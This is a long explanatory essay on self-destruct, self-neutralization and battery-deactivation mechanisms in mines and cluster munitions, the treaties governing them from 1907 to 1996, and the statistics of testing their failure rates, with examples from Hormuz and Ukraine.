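# Self-neutralization and recall of weapons when communication is cut

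## Weapons that can act after their users can no longer reach them

Most weapons finish acting within seconds or minutes after they are fired, but a mine can lie in place for years until a ship or vehicle sets it off, and some drones circle over an area until they find a target. If the war ends or the users lose contact with such a weapon, it keeps working unless something stops it. Since 1907 states have asked that some of these weapons stop by themselves, and engineers have responded with timers, switches that disable the fuze (the device that sets off the charge) and batteries that run down. The other approach is recall, which means ordering a weapon already in the field to stop, return or destroy itself.

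The mines Iran laid in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 are an example. On March 2, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran declared the strait closed, and it used small boats to mine the waterway. About a dozen Iranian mines were in the water that month, according to CBS News' *To avoid risk of mines, Navy directs ships* (2026). FDD's Long War Journal, in *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026), dates the announcement of a ceasefire to April 7, but the mines remained in the water. Ordinary radio signals fade out within a few metres of sea water, so a mine on the seabed cannot receive an order broadcast from the shore. Iran could not simply retrieve the mines either. Chihi (2026), in *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?*, reported that US officials had told the New York Times that Iran could not locate all the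 mines it had laid and that currents might have carried some away. The broadcaster NDTV, citing the same officials, added that Iran had placed the mines "haphazardly" and had let some of them drift.

Clearing the main shipping lane took until late August, and by then it was unclear how many mines had been laid. The Pentagon said that Iran had laid new mines on April 23, after the ceasefire. Those would result from a new decision, unlike mines left over from the fighting. In June, Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) estimated that there were about 80 mines; Iran had publicly confirmed neither the number nor the positions. Iran promised that summer to remove them, but the memorandum containing the promise collapsed and Iran never did, as Axios reported in *Trump* (2026). Instead, US Navy underwater drones searched the lane, and private contractors removed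 or blew up what they found. The US Navy's side swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the lane, of which US officials said only 11 were actual mines, according to Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026). Iran claimed to have laid more in September, according to Anadolu's *Iran claims new naval mines laid in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), and by November its Revolutionary Guards were announcing mine strikes on ships every day. Naval experts doubted these announcements, Stickings and Watkins (2026) reported in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*.

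A mine that sinks a warship the week after a ceasefire has hit the kind of target it was designed to hit. But nobody is supposed to sink that ship any more, and no sensor can detect that from a hull's magnetic field or the noise of its engines. Better target recognition therefore does not help with this problem, though it can help with the separate problem of weapons hitting the wrong target. The two problems make each other worse. Traffic through Hormuz had begun to grow again by late June, with the mines still in place, and a fuze that cannot distinguish a tanker from a frigate is more dangerous once the tankers come back.

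A land mine works much like a sea mine. It is a munition on, under or near the ground that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. Scatterable mines, which treaties call "remotely delivered", come from aircraft, artillery or dispensers and lie on the surface where they fall. A cluster munition opens in the air and releases many small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, that are meant to explode when they land. Those that fail to explode remain as duds, and some will still go off when somebody touches them. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead. It flies over an area until it or its operator picks a target, then dives into the target.

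Autonomous weapons, the newest group, identify, select and attack targets without an operator doing so. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that also deals with mines. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) traced the core problem with these weapons to the fact that the environment triggers them, so the user does not know or choose the specific target, or the time or place of the attack. This is also true of mines. The study's recommended controls include limits on how long a weapon may operate and mechanisms for deactivating it.

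### Three ways to stop a weapon

Here, a weapon stands down when it stops searching for targets and attacking them. It can do so because its timer or supplies run out, because it detects that it has lost contact, or because it receives an order.

A clock, a battery or a fuel tank can limit how long a weapon stays active without any outside signal. It depends on one working part, and jamming does not affect it. The drawback is that a ceasefire does not affect it either. If a mine's timer is set for thirty days and the fighting ends on the third, the mine stays live for another twenty-seven days even if every part works. The user set that limit before laying the mine, based on a guess about how long it would be needed.

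A weapon that stops when it loses contact must have had contact to begin with, which rules out most mines. Its receiver also can't distinguish between the possible causes of a lost signal. The weapon may be out of range, behind a hill or under enemy jamming, its antenna may have broken, or the operator may be dead. The designer therefore has to choose in advance what the weapon will do whenever the signal stops. An enemy with a jammer can switch off a weapon that stops too readily, but one that waits too long may still be searching for targets after the fighting has ended. A weapon that stops only when it loses the signal will also carry on after a ceasefire if the link still works and the operator's station keeps sending its routine signal.

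Of these methods, only an order is given at the moment someone decides to stop. For it to work, someone must remember to send it, the message must arrive, and the receiver must accept it as genuine. An order is the first method to fail when communication is cut, which is why it is useful to build one of the other methods into the weapon as well. The oldest treaty on the subject starts from this situation.

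### The rule of 1907

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a hull strikes them, and some broke loose and drifted into shipping routes. In 1907, delegates at the Second Peace Conference in The Hague drew up the eighth Hague Convention. They conceded in its preamble that they could not ban such mines altogether, so they set conditions in Article 1 on how states build them (text published by the U.S. State Department).

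Under that article, states may lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their mark.

Each of these conditions requires a part that responds to a physical event without needing a message. A drifting mine can use a clock that starts when the mine leaves the ship, because nobody controls it after that. On an anchored mine, the pull of the mooring cable can hold a switch closed, so that the firing circuit opens when the cable breaks. A torpedo can flood and sink at the end of its run.

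Article 1 never requires an anchored mine to become harmless while it stays on its mooring. Article 3 commits the belligerents only to "do their utmost" to make such mines harmless "within a limited time", without giving a figure, and to announce the danger zones once they stop watching the mines. Under Article 5, each power removes its own mines after the war. Other clauses weaken the rules further. States that do not yet own suitable mines must convert their stocks "as soon as possible", again with no date, and under Article 7 the Convention applies only if every belligerent is a party to it.

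Article 7 alone kept the Convention from strictly binding anyone in either world war. Russia never joined, as Plotnikov (2025) points out in *International Law on Naval Mines*, and it was at war from the first days of August 1914. By the Second World War navies were also laying many influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field, sound or pressure without touching it. The 1907 text does not mention them. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, thought that the mining campaigns of both wars had amply shown how insufficient the rules were. His judgment of the law does not establish how many of the mines that broke loose had become harmless, so the two wars provide rather little evidence about whether the mechanisms worked.

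Despite the treaty's failings, its idea survives in the principles that now govern naval mines. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts 2014) lists among them that belligerents must keep some control over the mines they lay, or be able to make them safe if they lose it. Lawyers disagree about how far the Convention itself binds states that never joined. Plotnikov counts only 28 ratifications and argues that the text reflects older principles of customary law but is not itself customary law, though the article's abstract goes further and calls customary status highly likely. Plotnikov reads military manuals as either extending the rules to influence mines or leaving the question open.

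The war in the Black Sea has shown how hard it is to check compliance. Anchored mines there sometimes go adrift, and often nobody can establish whose they are, partly because Russia, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, seized Ukrainian mines in Crimea in 2014. Plotnikov also considers a hypothetical sea drone, anchored off an enemy coast, with software that attacks any vessel matching the description of an enemy warship. If the drone is still there after the war ends, the closest rule Plotnikov can find is Article 5 of the 1907 convention, under which the state that put it there has to remove it.

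### Inoperable, harmless, gone

The delegates of 1907 did not define "harmless". States were more careful in the 1990s, when they strengthened the CCW's protocol on mines in response to what the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) describes as their increasing human toll. The outcome was *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II. It does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea, so it would not have helped in Hormuz, but its Article 2 contains the definitions that matter here:

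- A self-destruction mechanism is an "incorporated or externally attached automatically-functioning mechanism" that "secures the destruction of the munition". An example is a clock inside a mine that fires the main charge after a set number of hours.
- A self-neutralization mechanism is an "incorporated automatically-functioning mechanism which renders inoperable the munition" around it. A clock that permanently opens the firing circuit, and leaves the charge unexploded, would qualify.
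- Self-deactivating means "automatically rendering a munition inoperable" through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component" that it cannot work without. The Protocol's own example is a battery: once it is flat, an electrical fuze cannot fire.

The difference between neutralization and deactivation matters in practice because a neutralizing mechanism has to act at the right moment and may fail, while deactivation only requires a battery to run out. This is presumably why, under Article 6, scatterable mines aimed at vehicles should have, "to the extent feasible", an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with self-deactivation as the back-up. Scatterable anti-personnel mines must also meet numerical limits in an annex. Article 2 defines remote control as "control by commands from a distance", but it has no term for a weapon that stops because contact has ended.

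An inoperable mine's fuze no longer fires the charge as designed, but the charge is still there, and someone who finds the mine may burn it or saw it open for the explosive. Some mines also carry an anti-handling device, a second trigger set off by tampering. Article 3 prohibits the use of a self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine itself has stopped, evidently because a truck could drive over such a mine safely but a person who picked it up would be killed.

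Strictly speaking, harmless is a stronger condition than inoperable. The difference may not matter to the captain of a passing tanker, but it may matter a great deal to a fisherman who hauls the weapon up in a net.

A mine that has been made harmless is still in the ground or the water, and both treaties treat its removal as a separate duty. The 1907 treaty contains the promise to make mines harmless in Article 3 and the promise to remove them in Article 5. Under Article 10 of Amended Protocol II, states must clear, remove or destroy their mines without delay once active hostilities end, or else keep them fenced and guarded. The article makes no exception for mines that have switched themselves off.

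Self-destruction is the only one of the defined mechanisms that gets rid of the mine, but the explosion may surprise people nearby. If it fails, it can leave a live mine behind. Neutralization and deactivation are quieter, but they leave a mine that looks the same from the outside as a working one. In Hormuz, clearance teams had to deal with more than 200 suspicious objects because of 11 mines. If all 11 had neutralized themselves on the day of the ceasefire, no ship would have struck a working mine in that lane, but the teams would still have had to search it because shipowners could not have known that the mines no longer worked.

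## How a mine stops itself: timers, neutralizing mechanisms and batteries

American scatterable mines combine two of these mechanisms. A timer should blow the mine up after some hours or days. If it does not, the battery should go flat within about four months and leave the fuze without power. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, reproduces the US Army's description of this sequence from a 1998 field manual. All the Army's scatterable mines go through similar stages, although the dispensers and time settings differ.

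### From launch to flat battery

A mine needs two arming signals at launch. One is usually physical, such as the spin of an artillery shell, acceleration, or the separation of a stack of mines. The other is electronic and also starts the self-destruct timer. According to the manual, the mine requires both signals for safety. Dropping a crate may jolt the mines inside, but it does not supply the electronic signal.

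A battery inside the mine supplies its power. According to the National Academies' *Current Types of U.S. Landmines*, the anti-tank mines have reserve cells, an electronic fuze and an electric detonator. A reserve cell keeps its ingredients apart until something activates it, typically the shock of launch, so it can be stored for years and starts to run down only when someone uses the mine.

A delay called the safe-separation time follows, during which the mines come to rest and the vehicle or aircraft that dropped them gets away. According to GAO, two artillery-delivered types must also settle within 30 seconds of impact, or they never arm. When the delay ends, each mine tests its own circuits, and about 0.5% of mines fail and explode at once. This removes some faulty mines when the user's own troops should be well clear. The test only catches faults present in those first minutes, so it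 misses a connection that breaks in the heat a week later.

Mines that pass the self-test stay active until a target sets them off or the timer runs out. The National Academies list these settings:

| System | Targets | Delivery | Time to self-destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADAM | People | Artillery | 4 or 48 hours, fixed at the factory |
| RAAMS | Vehicles | Artillery | 4 or 48 hours, fixed at the factory |
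| Gator | Both | Aircraft | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, chosen by the pilot before release |
| Volcano | Both, or vehicles only | Helicopter or ground vehicle | 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, chosen at launch |
| MOPMS | Both | Portable dispenser | 4 hours, with up to three extensions |
| Hornet | Vehicles | By hand | 30 days |

MOPMS is the only scatterable system here whose users can extend the self-destruct time. The Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, a 1998 briefing for members of Congress, gives the maximum as 16 hours, which matches the original four hours plus three extensions. Soldiers can also detonate these mines on command. If they do neither, perhaps because they are dead or their transmitter has broken, the mines should blow up when the current period ends.

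Mines self-destruct at 80 to 100% of their set time. Four-hour mines start to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and 15-day mines after 12 days. The margin presumably allows for inaccurate timers, so that mines explode early rather than late. The user therefore cannot count on a full minefield during the last fifth of the period.

According to the manual, 2 to 5% of American scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, although none should remain once the set time is up. Soldiers must treat any mine they find after that time as unexploded ordnance. Disposal teams normally wait 22 days before they deal with Gator mines. A Defense Department disposal expert told GAO that this is the longest setting, 15 days, plus a 50% safety margin.

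A mine whose four-hour timer has failed may remain live until its battery runs down. The Army's mine office put the battery's life at 90 to 120 days.

### Parts that must act and a part that must run out

A mine destroys itself at the set time only if its clock has kept running, its battery still has enough power, and its detonator fires. If any of these fails, the mine stays where it is, and the danger depends on which part failed. If the battery is dead or the detonator doesn't work, the mine cannot fire at a passing tank either. But if only the clock has stopped, the sensor and detonator still work, and the mine is as dangerous as it was on the first day.

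A battery, by contrast, runs down even if the clock fails. Most faults also leave the mine inoperable. For example, a short circuit drains the battery sooner, and a broken wire cuts off power to the fuze. In this sense, self-deactivation is a passive way of stopping a mine, while self-destruction and self-neutralization are active ways.

A mine has a timer mainly because its battery doesn't run out at a precise time. Battery life varies with the temperature and with the current the mine draws. The battery also has to last the full 15 days in the worst conditions, so in ordinary conditions it will last a good deal longer. A commander who wants to send troops across the ground on the third day can't wait for the battery to run out.

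The deactivation also has to be permanent. The Congressional Research Service calls a mine "non-reconstitutable" if nobody can reactivate it without a manufacturing plant or something comparable. A mine that a finder could reactivate with a new battery would not qualify. A mine that appears dead may still be live. GAO reports that in one Gator test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when triggered but activated when someone picked it up and shook it.

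Passive stopping works only if the fuze depends on a battery, so it cannot disable a mine with a purely mechanical pressure fuze.

### The limits of 1996

The Technical Annex of *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* attaches numbers to both mechanisms. States must design and construct scatterable anti-personnel mines so that:

- no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days after emplacement;
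- a back-up self-deactivation feature, in combination with the self-destruction mechanism, leaves no more than one in 1,000 activated mines able to "function as a mine" 120 days after emplacement.

The limits apply only to "activated" mines, so they exclude mines that never armed. In the Gator tests that GAO describes, 95% of the anti-personnel mines that survived the impact armed themselves. The other 5% would not count towards either limit, although they still contain their explosive. The phrase "designed and constructed" makes the figures a standard for the design, and the annex does not prescribe any test that an outsider could use to check them.

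The limits are also rather generous between the two dates. At day 30, up to 100 of 1,000 activated mines may have failed to self-destruct, and the annex does not require any of those to be inoperable before day 120. If farmers return to their land on day 40, one mine in ten could still be live without anyone having broken the rule.

The same two limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside an area that is marked, fenced and guarded. Mines that throw their fragments in a narrow arc are also exempt, even without a fence, for up to 72 hours if the unit using them stays right beside them and keeps civilians away. For mines made before the Protocol entered into force, states could defer compliance for up to nine years after that date. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, gives the date as 3 December 1998, so the last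 of these deferrals ended in December 2007. In the meantime, scatterable anti-personnel mines had to meet at least one of the two requirements.

Anti-vehicle mines have no fixed time limit. Article 6 requires only that a scatterable anti-vehicle mine, "to the extent feasible", stop functioning when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was laid. The user decides when that is, so an army that expects to need a minefield for a year could argue that a year is the right setting. The duty does not cover anti-vehicle mines laid by hand. UNODA's summary does not reflect the feasibility qualification, since it describes self-destruction and self-deactivation as compulsory for every mine delivered by aircraft, artillery or missiles.

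One weapon can fall under both rules. According to GAO, the US Air Force's version of the Gator dispenser holds 72 anti-tank mines and 22 anti-personnel mines. The numerical limits apply only to the 22 anti-personnel mines, although all 94 mines land in the same area.

### The arithmetic of a back-up

Suppose an army lays 1,000 anti-personnel mines that arm correctly and only just meet the limits. Of these, 100 fail to self-destruct. After 120 days only 1 may still work, so self-deactivation has to succeed in 99 of the 100:

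share still live = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those that also fail to deactivate

1/1,000 = 1/10 × 1/100

If the timers fail less often than the limit allows, the batteries can be less reliable. At the field manual's failure rate of 2 to 5%, 20 to 50 of every 1,000 mines would fail to self-destruct, and deactivation would be allowed to fail in one of every 20 to 50 of those. The calculation is weak because the deactivation failure rate applies only to mines that have already failed to self-destruct. They are not a random sample, since whatever damaged the timer may also have affected the power supply.

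Two hypothetical examples show what a shared-cause failure is. A fault could stop the clock and also reduce the current the mine draws, so the mine would not blow up and its battery would last far longer than the designer expected. A designer could also create the problem by using one clock both to fire the charge and to switch on a circuit that drains the battery, since a stopped clock would disable both.

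If such a fault affects 5 in every 1,000 mines and the total that fail to self-destruct stays at 100, the mines still meet the 10% limit. But all 5 mines with the shared fault stay live. Deactivation also fails in one in 100 of the other 95, as before, which adds 0.95. About 6 mines per 1,000 are then live after 120 days, six times the 120-day limit.

Testing the two mechanisms separately would not reveal this. Engineers would find that 10% of the timers fail and that about 15 of the 1,000 batteries do not run down on time, 5 because of the shared fault and roughly 10 for other reasons. Multiplying 10% by 1.5% would give them 1.5 live mines per 1,000, a quarter of the true number. Better timers would not solve the problem, because even if every mine without the shared fault blew itself up on schedule, 5 would be left. The design can stay within the limit only if the shared fault affects no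 more than one mine in 1,000.

This makes the official American figures, which are much better than the treaty requires, hard to assess. In 1998 the Congressional Research Service reported an Army figure of 99.9999% for the reliability of self-destruction. In 2002 the Army's mine office gave GAO a figure of 99.99%, which implies a hundred times as many failures, and at least 99.999% for self-deactivation. If the two mechanisms failed independently, the 2002 figures would imply at most one live mine in a billion. The Department of Defense's 2020 statement *Landmine Policy* puts the chance that an American mine is still active after its set period at 6 in 1 million, 6,000 times higher than the product of the 2002 figures, without showing the calculation. A fault that disabled both mechanisms in one mine in 10,000 would leave 100 live mines per million, about 17 times the 2020 figure.

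None of this proves that American mines have such a fault. However, the Defense Department told GAO that every US mine since 1970 has used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, and the auditors concluded that problems found in some of the mines might affect others. The mines also have age in common. *Area denial*, a U.S. Army article on these weapons, lists system age and battery life among the difficulties of keeping the older ones in service.

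Faults also tend to come in batches. After one production lot of ADAM mines failed a stockpile test, the Army suspended the lot. If 0.5% of a million mines share a fault, the 5,000 bad ones may be spread evenly or may all come from the same lot. If they come from the same lot, most minefields would be fine but a few would be full of live mines, and tests on other lots would miss the fault. After the 1991 war, a clearance company found nearly 2,000 unexploded American scatterable mines in one sector of Kuwait, which is at least a reason to doubt the highest official figures.

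### Timers in Russian mines

Much less is publicly known about the mines Russia has used in Ukraine since 2022. The most modern of them is the POM-3, a scatterable anti-personnel mine that Russia unveiled in 2015. F. and Jenzen-Jones (2022) report in *Russian POM-3 anti-personnel landmines documented in Ukraine (2022)* that photographs from the Kharkiv region in March 2022 showed four POM-3s with a dispensing cassette marked 2021. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up vibrations, and the fuze compares them with stored patterns of human footsteps. If the match is good and the steps are getting stronger, the mine throws its warhead about a metre into the air, where it explodes.

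Sources disagree about how a POM-3 stops. F. and Jenzen-Jones (2022) write that it stays armed for a variable period and then disarms itself, which would be self-neutralization. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine* (2022) mentions a device that reportedly destroys the mine after hours or days. The difference matters to a clearance team that finds a POM-3 intact after its active period should have ended. Under the first account the mine may have worked as designed, but under the second its self-destruct device has failed and it may be live.

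There is some indirect evidence that a mine's battery could act as a back-up to its timer. Fenix Insight's *POM-3*, an entry in a munitions database, describes the mine's arming delay as pyromechanical (using a small pyrotechnic charge and moving parts) and its detection system as electronic. An electronic sensor needs power, so a flat battery should leave the mine unable to detect anyone. However, F. and Jenzen-Jones give no battery life and no rate at which the mine fails to disarm. They are also cautious about the claim that artificial intelligence lets the mine recognize friendly soldiers, which no independent source has established.

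The older PFM-1S is a small plastic mine with a pressure fuze and a nominal self-destruct time of 40 hours. OSMP (2026), an online collection of munition photographs with analysts' notes, warns that it may remain active for far longer. Because the fuze is mechanical, there is no battery to run down and disable the mine, so a PFM-1S that fails to self-destruct does not become safer after 120 days. The PFM-1 is otherwise the same but has no self-destruct mechanism, so anyone who finds one of these mines on the third day cannot assume it is safe.

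Another Russian mine, the POM-2S, self-destructs after 4 to 100 hours, according to a forum post by the collector pzgr40, *pom 2s self righting anti personel mine with self destruct mechanism russia*. The post is weak evidence for a technical specification, but if the range is right, the longest time is 25 times the shortest. According to the American manual, by contrast, a mine should explode within the last fifth of its set time.

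Russian forces also now deliver some of these mines in ways their designers did not intend. OSMP (2026) describes attack drones that eject PTM-3 anti-vehicle mines in mid-air on the way to their main target; an arming delay gives the mines time to reach the ground. Fenix Insight's *POM-3 modified for dropping by UAV* (2025) documents POM-3 mines fitted with a piece of heated and moulded PVC pipe and an additional fuze so that a drone could drop them. It was unclear whether the parachute, which normally turns the mine upright, was still inside. On American mines, the launch supplies the signals that arm the mine and start its timer. If the POM-3 depends on its normal launch in a similar way, an improvised drop could leave it unarmed, or arm it without starting the timer.

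## What a failure rate counts and how many tests it takes to show one

In an American test of Volcano mines, 66 of 564 mines failed. According to GAO, the failures included 24 mines that never armed, six that blew up too early and one that blew up too late. Only one was a hazardous dud, a dud that could still explode. The failure rate was therefore 11.7% counting all failures, or 0.2% counting only hazardous duds. A commander who wants a minefield to stop tanks needs the larger figure, while the smaller one is more relevant to people who cross the field a week later, at least if the 24 mines that never armed are harmless.

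### Four quantities with one name

Engineers, officials and campaigners use "failure rate" for at least four different things:

| The munition fails if it... | Where the figure is used |
| --- | --- |
| does not explode on impact | Bomblets and shells. A self-destruct fuze may still destroy the bomblet seconds later. |
| does not self-destruct on time | Amended Protocol II: at most 10% after 30 days |
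| still works as a mine | Amended Protocol II: at most 1 in 1,000 after 120 days |
| lies on the ground with its fuze armed | The hazardous dud rate |

A mine whose battery dies on the second day has failed to self-destruct, but it no longer works as a mine. This may explain why a US Army field manual said 2 to 5% of mines fail to self-destruct as intended, while the Army's mine office claimed 99.99% reliability. Both figures could be right if nearly all of those 2 to 5% broke on landing, never armed or went off early.

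An Army study from July 2000 is harder to reconcile with the official claim. It put the dud rate of RAAM, the artillery-delivered anti-tank mine, at over 7% with the short timer and over 10% with the long one. If 10% of the mines are duds and only 1 mine in 10,000 is live, no more than 1 dud in 1,000 can be live. The Defense Department complained that GAO had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so exaggerated how often mines fail. But the RAAM and Volcano figures come from the military's own data on mines.

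Whether one counts bombs or bomblets also matters. *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, Østern's presentation for the aid and mine-clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid, compares 500 ordinary bombs with 500 cluster bombs that hold 202 bomblets each. At a 5% failure rate, the ordinary bombs leave 25 unexploded items and the cluster bombs leave 5,050.

### Are unarmed duds harmless?

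In 2007 Germany proposed a CCW protocol against bomblets with a "dangerous dud rate" of 1% or more, a rate that would count only armed duds. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of an Israeli artillery bomblet with a self-destruct fuze, gives an example of what such a rule leaves out. Suppose testers fire 5,000 bomblets and find 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the dangerous dud rate is 0.7%, so the bomblet would pass and the other 315 duds would not count.

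Converting between the total dud rate and the armed dud rate requires knowing what share of duds are armed, and that share varies a lot. In Norwegian trials of the M85 in 2006, 9 of 104 duds were armed. For American bomblets, a field manual cited by GAO gives a share of about half. A limit of 1% armed duds would allow about 2% duds in total at the American ratio and more than 11% at the Norwegian one.

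In a 2007 letter to an Australian Senate committee, Israel Military Industries (IMI), which makes the M85, compared the weapon's hazardous dud rate, which it gave as 0.06%, with UN figures of 20 to 40% for American bomblets. King and colleagues point out that the American figures obviously covered all duds, not just hazardous ones.

Even the definition of a hazardous dud varies. Under a US military specification, on a page headed *Disposition of Duds*, an armed mine counts as one only if it detonates after its self-destruct time because its fuze fires, something disturbs it or its power source runs down. The last cause suggests that a mine might explode while its battery is dying, which casts a little doubt on the idea that a flat battery makes a mine safe.

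Counting only armed duds makes sense if unarmed ones are harmless. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment tested that assumption on the duds from the 2006 trials: 95 M85s and 41 bomblets of a German type, the DM1383, all unarmed. Its scientists expected none to explode. They put the duds in a running cement mixer for up to 30 minutes to imitate rough handling and transport. They also dropped duds up to three times from 12 metres onto a steel floor, to imitate throwing them at a wall. They put those that survived into a bonfire.

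| Test | M85 duds that detonated | DM1383 duds that detonated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cement mixer | 18 of 93 (19.4%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Drop onto steel | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Bonfire | 9.1% | 16.7% |

In the mixer, 32 of 133 duds exploded, or 24%. The drop and bonfire figures may be a bit low, because duds that exploded in one test could not go on to the next, leaving less sensitive ones for the later tests. Most of the duds in the bonfire burned, many of them violently, without detonating.

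The M85 arms when a slide in its fuze moves sideways and brings the detonator beneath the striker. A spring-loaded pin blocks the slide until the spin of the shell pulls the pin outwards. IMI had claimed that this design prevents anyone from arming a dud by accident. A cement mixer turns far too slowly to move the pin by spin alone, but King and colleagues concluded that slow rotation, knocks and vibration together were enough. When testers held inert bomblets by their ribbons, one light hammer blow could arm them.

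Half an hour in a cement mixer is worse than most of what happens to a dud in a field, so 24% is not the chance that a dud will kill the person who picks it up. The sample was also fairly small, so the true share for these duds under these conditions could be from about 17 to 32%. But the trials refute the claim that unarmed duds of these types are harmless. If the 5,000 bomblets in the example were M85s, about 61 of the 315 unarmed duds would explode in a mixer. Adding the 35 armed duds gives 96, or 1.9% of the bomblets fired, which is almost three times the hazardous dud rate.

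The implications for mines are less clear. The United States' *Information on Technical Measures Related to AV Mines* (2002), a paper for a CCW expert meeting, states that "non-activated mines are harmless". American scatterable mines arm electronically and need battery power, so a jolt may be much less likely to arm them than to arm an M85. The Norwegian trials did not include any such mines, but they do show that both a manufacturer and the scientists who design the tests can be wrong about this.

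### How many tests without a failure

Suppose that a share p of all mines would fail and that testers try n of them, chosen at random. Each mine works with probability 1 − p. If the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none at all is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

By convention, testers ask for 95% confidence. This means that they rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The number of tests they need follows from setting the expression equal to 0.05:

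n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Testers need 2,995 trials without a failure to show that fewer than 0.1% of mines fail, and about 300,000 to show that fewer than one in 100,000 fail. After n tests without a failure, they can put the true rate below about 3/n.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. The factor of 3 is for 95% confidence, and it rises to about 4.6 for 99%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such studies, adds that it also matters how thoroughly the researchers looked. This applies to mines too, since a tester could easily have mistaken for dead the Gator mine that activated only when someone picked it up and shook it.

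In the table that King and colleagues give for a failure rate limit of 0.1%, one failure raises the required number of trials from 2,995 to 4,742, and two failures raise it to 6,294. They suggest that testers who see a failure can carry on until they reach the larger number. That is a bit too lenient, since each extension gives the munition another chance to pass. A munition with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass 5% of the time at 2,995 trials, but about 9% of the time if testers could extend the test to 4,742 and then 6,294 trials.

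The probability that the failure rate is below the limit depends on both the test results and what one knew about the mine beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%. Someone with good physical reasons to trust the design can reasonably be more confident than the test alone would justify.

### The 67,000 mines that left none live

The US Army's mine office told GAO in 2002 that it had tested almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground over 14 years and that none were live afterwards. In its CCW paper the same year, the United States gave the exact numbers as 35,093 anti-personnel and 31,165 anti-vehicle mines, or 66,258 in total, with none live after 15 days. By the rule of three, the share of live mines under the test conditions was below about 1 in 22,000. For either kind alone, the bound is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 12,000.

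This is a good result. The tests were more than 20 times as many as one would need to show a live share below the treaty limit of 1 in 1,000. But most of the official American figures are much more ambitious than that:

| Figure | Where it comes from | Tests needed without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | Army's mine office, failure to self-destruct | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Army's mine office, failure to self-deactivate | 300,000 |
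| 6 in 1 million | Department of Defense, mine still active after its set period | 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | United States, failure to self-destruct | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | Product of the Army's two figures | 3 billion |

The 66,258 tests are enough to show only the first of these. Even then, they don't match it perfectly, because the testers counted only live mines. A mine whose self-destruct mechanism failed and whose fuze was also dead would not have counted, though it would still have been on the ground.

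GAO notes that the Army based both of its reliability figures on these tests. This is odd for the self-deactivation figure, because the batteries take 90 to 120 days to run down and the tests found no live mines after 15 days. That left no live mine on which to test the battery as a back-up. Separate tests of the batteries would miss any failure with a cause common to both mechanisms.

The figure of one in a billion assumes that the two failures are independent. No test could confirm that figure, because doing so would take 3 billion tests, 200 times the number of self-destructing mines the United States owned in 2002 (about 15 million).

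The United States also made an argument for the battery that did not depend on counting mines. It compared self-deactivation to a flashlight left switched on and said that self-deactivation "always works". Since most faults leave a mine inoperable, deactivation should fail much less often than a timer, but this argument doesn't give a failure rate. Whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million depends on rare faults that the designers did not think of.

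The Volcano test also fits rather badly with the clean record. If the true rate of live mines were 1 in 22,000, a test of 564 mines would have only about a 2.5% chance of finding at least one. The testers may have been unlucky, or the Volcano test may not have been among the 67,000. The two results may also measure different things, because a mine with a four-hour timer could be a hazardous dud on the second day and dead by the fifteenth.

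### Why more of the same tests would not help

The rule of three is valid only for mines like those in the test, under the same conditions. Suppose that 1 mine in 100,000 stays live on firm ground and 1 in 100 in deep mud. If a tenth of all mines land in mud, about 1 in 1,000 will stay live in the field. Testers who work only on firm ground will find a rate close to 1 in 100,000, and testing more mines there will make them more certain of that rate without bringing it closer to the rate in the field.

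The Norwegian trials of the M85 show how this can happen. The range at Hjerkinn is a flat field of sand and gravel, where sensors record the time and position of every explosion. The impact fuze nearly always works on such hard ground, so the self-destruct fuze is rarely needed. Of 9,408 bomblets, King and colleagues found only 35 that had armed and then failed to explode on impact. The self-destruct fuze destroyed 26 of these and failed on the other 9. The trial therefore tested self-destruction only 35 times, and the self-destruct fuze's failure rate could be anything from roughly 12 to 43%. More bomblets would have depended on that fuze in mud or thick vegetation.

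Hard ground affects mines differently. According to field manuals cited by GAO, scatterable mines tend to break apart on concrete and asphalt, and become less reliable on sand, snow, hillsides and vegetation. The United States said its own tests covered the "full range of conditions" but did not list them.

Testers can add some of these conditions, but not all. In 1999 the Norwegians planted spruce trees on the range, found no bomblets caught in them and concluded that vegetation made no difference, but olive trees in Lebanon later caught many. In 2006 the testers stopped for a day because noise from wind above 20 knots interfered with the acoustic sensors. The more duds a realistic test produces, the more dangerous it becomes to dig them out of snow or mud and examine them.

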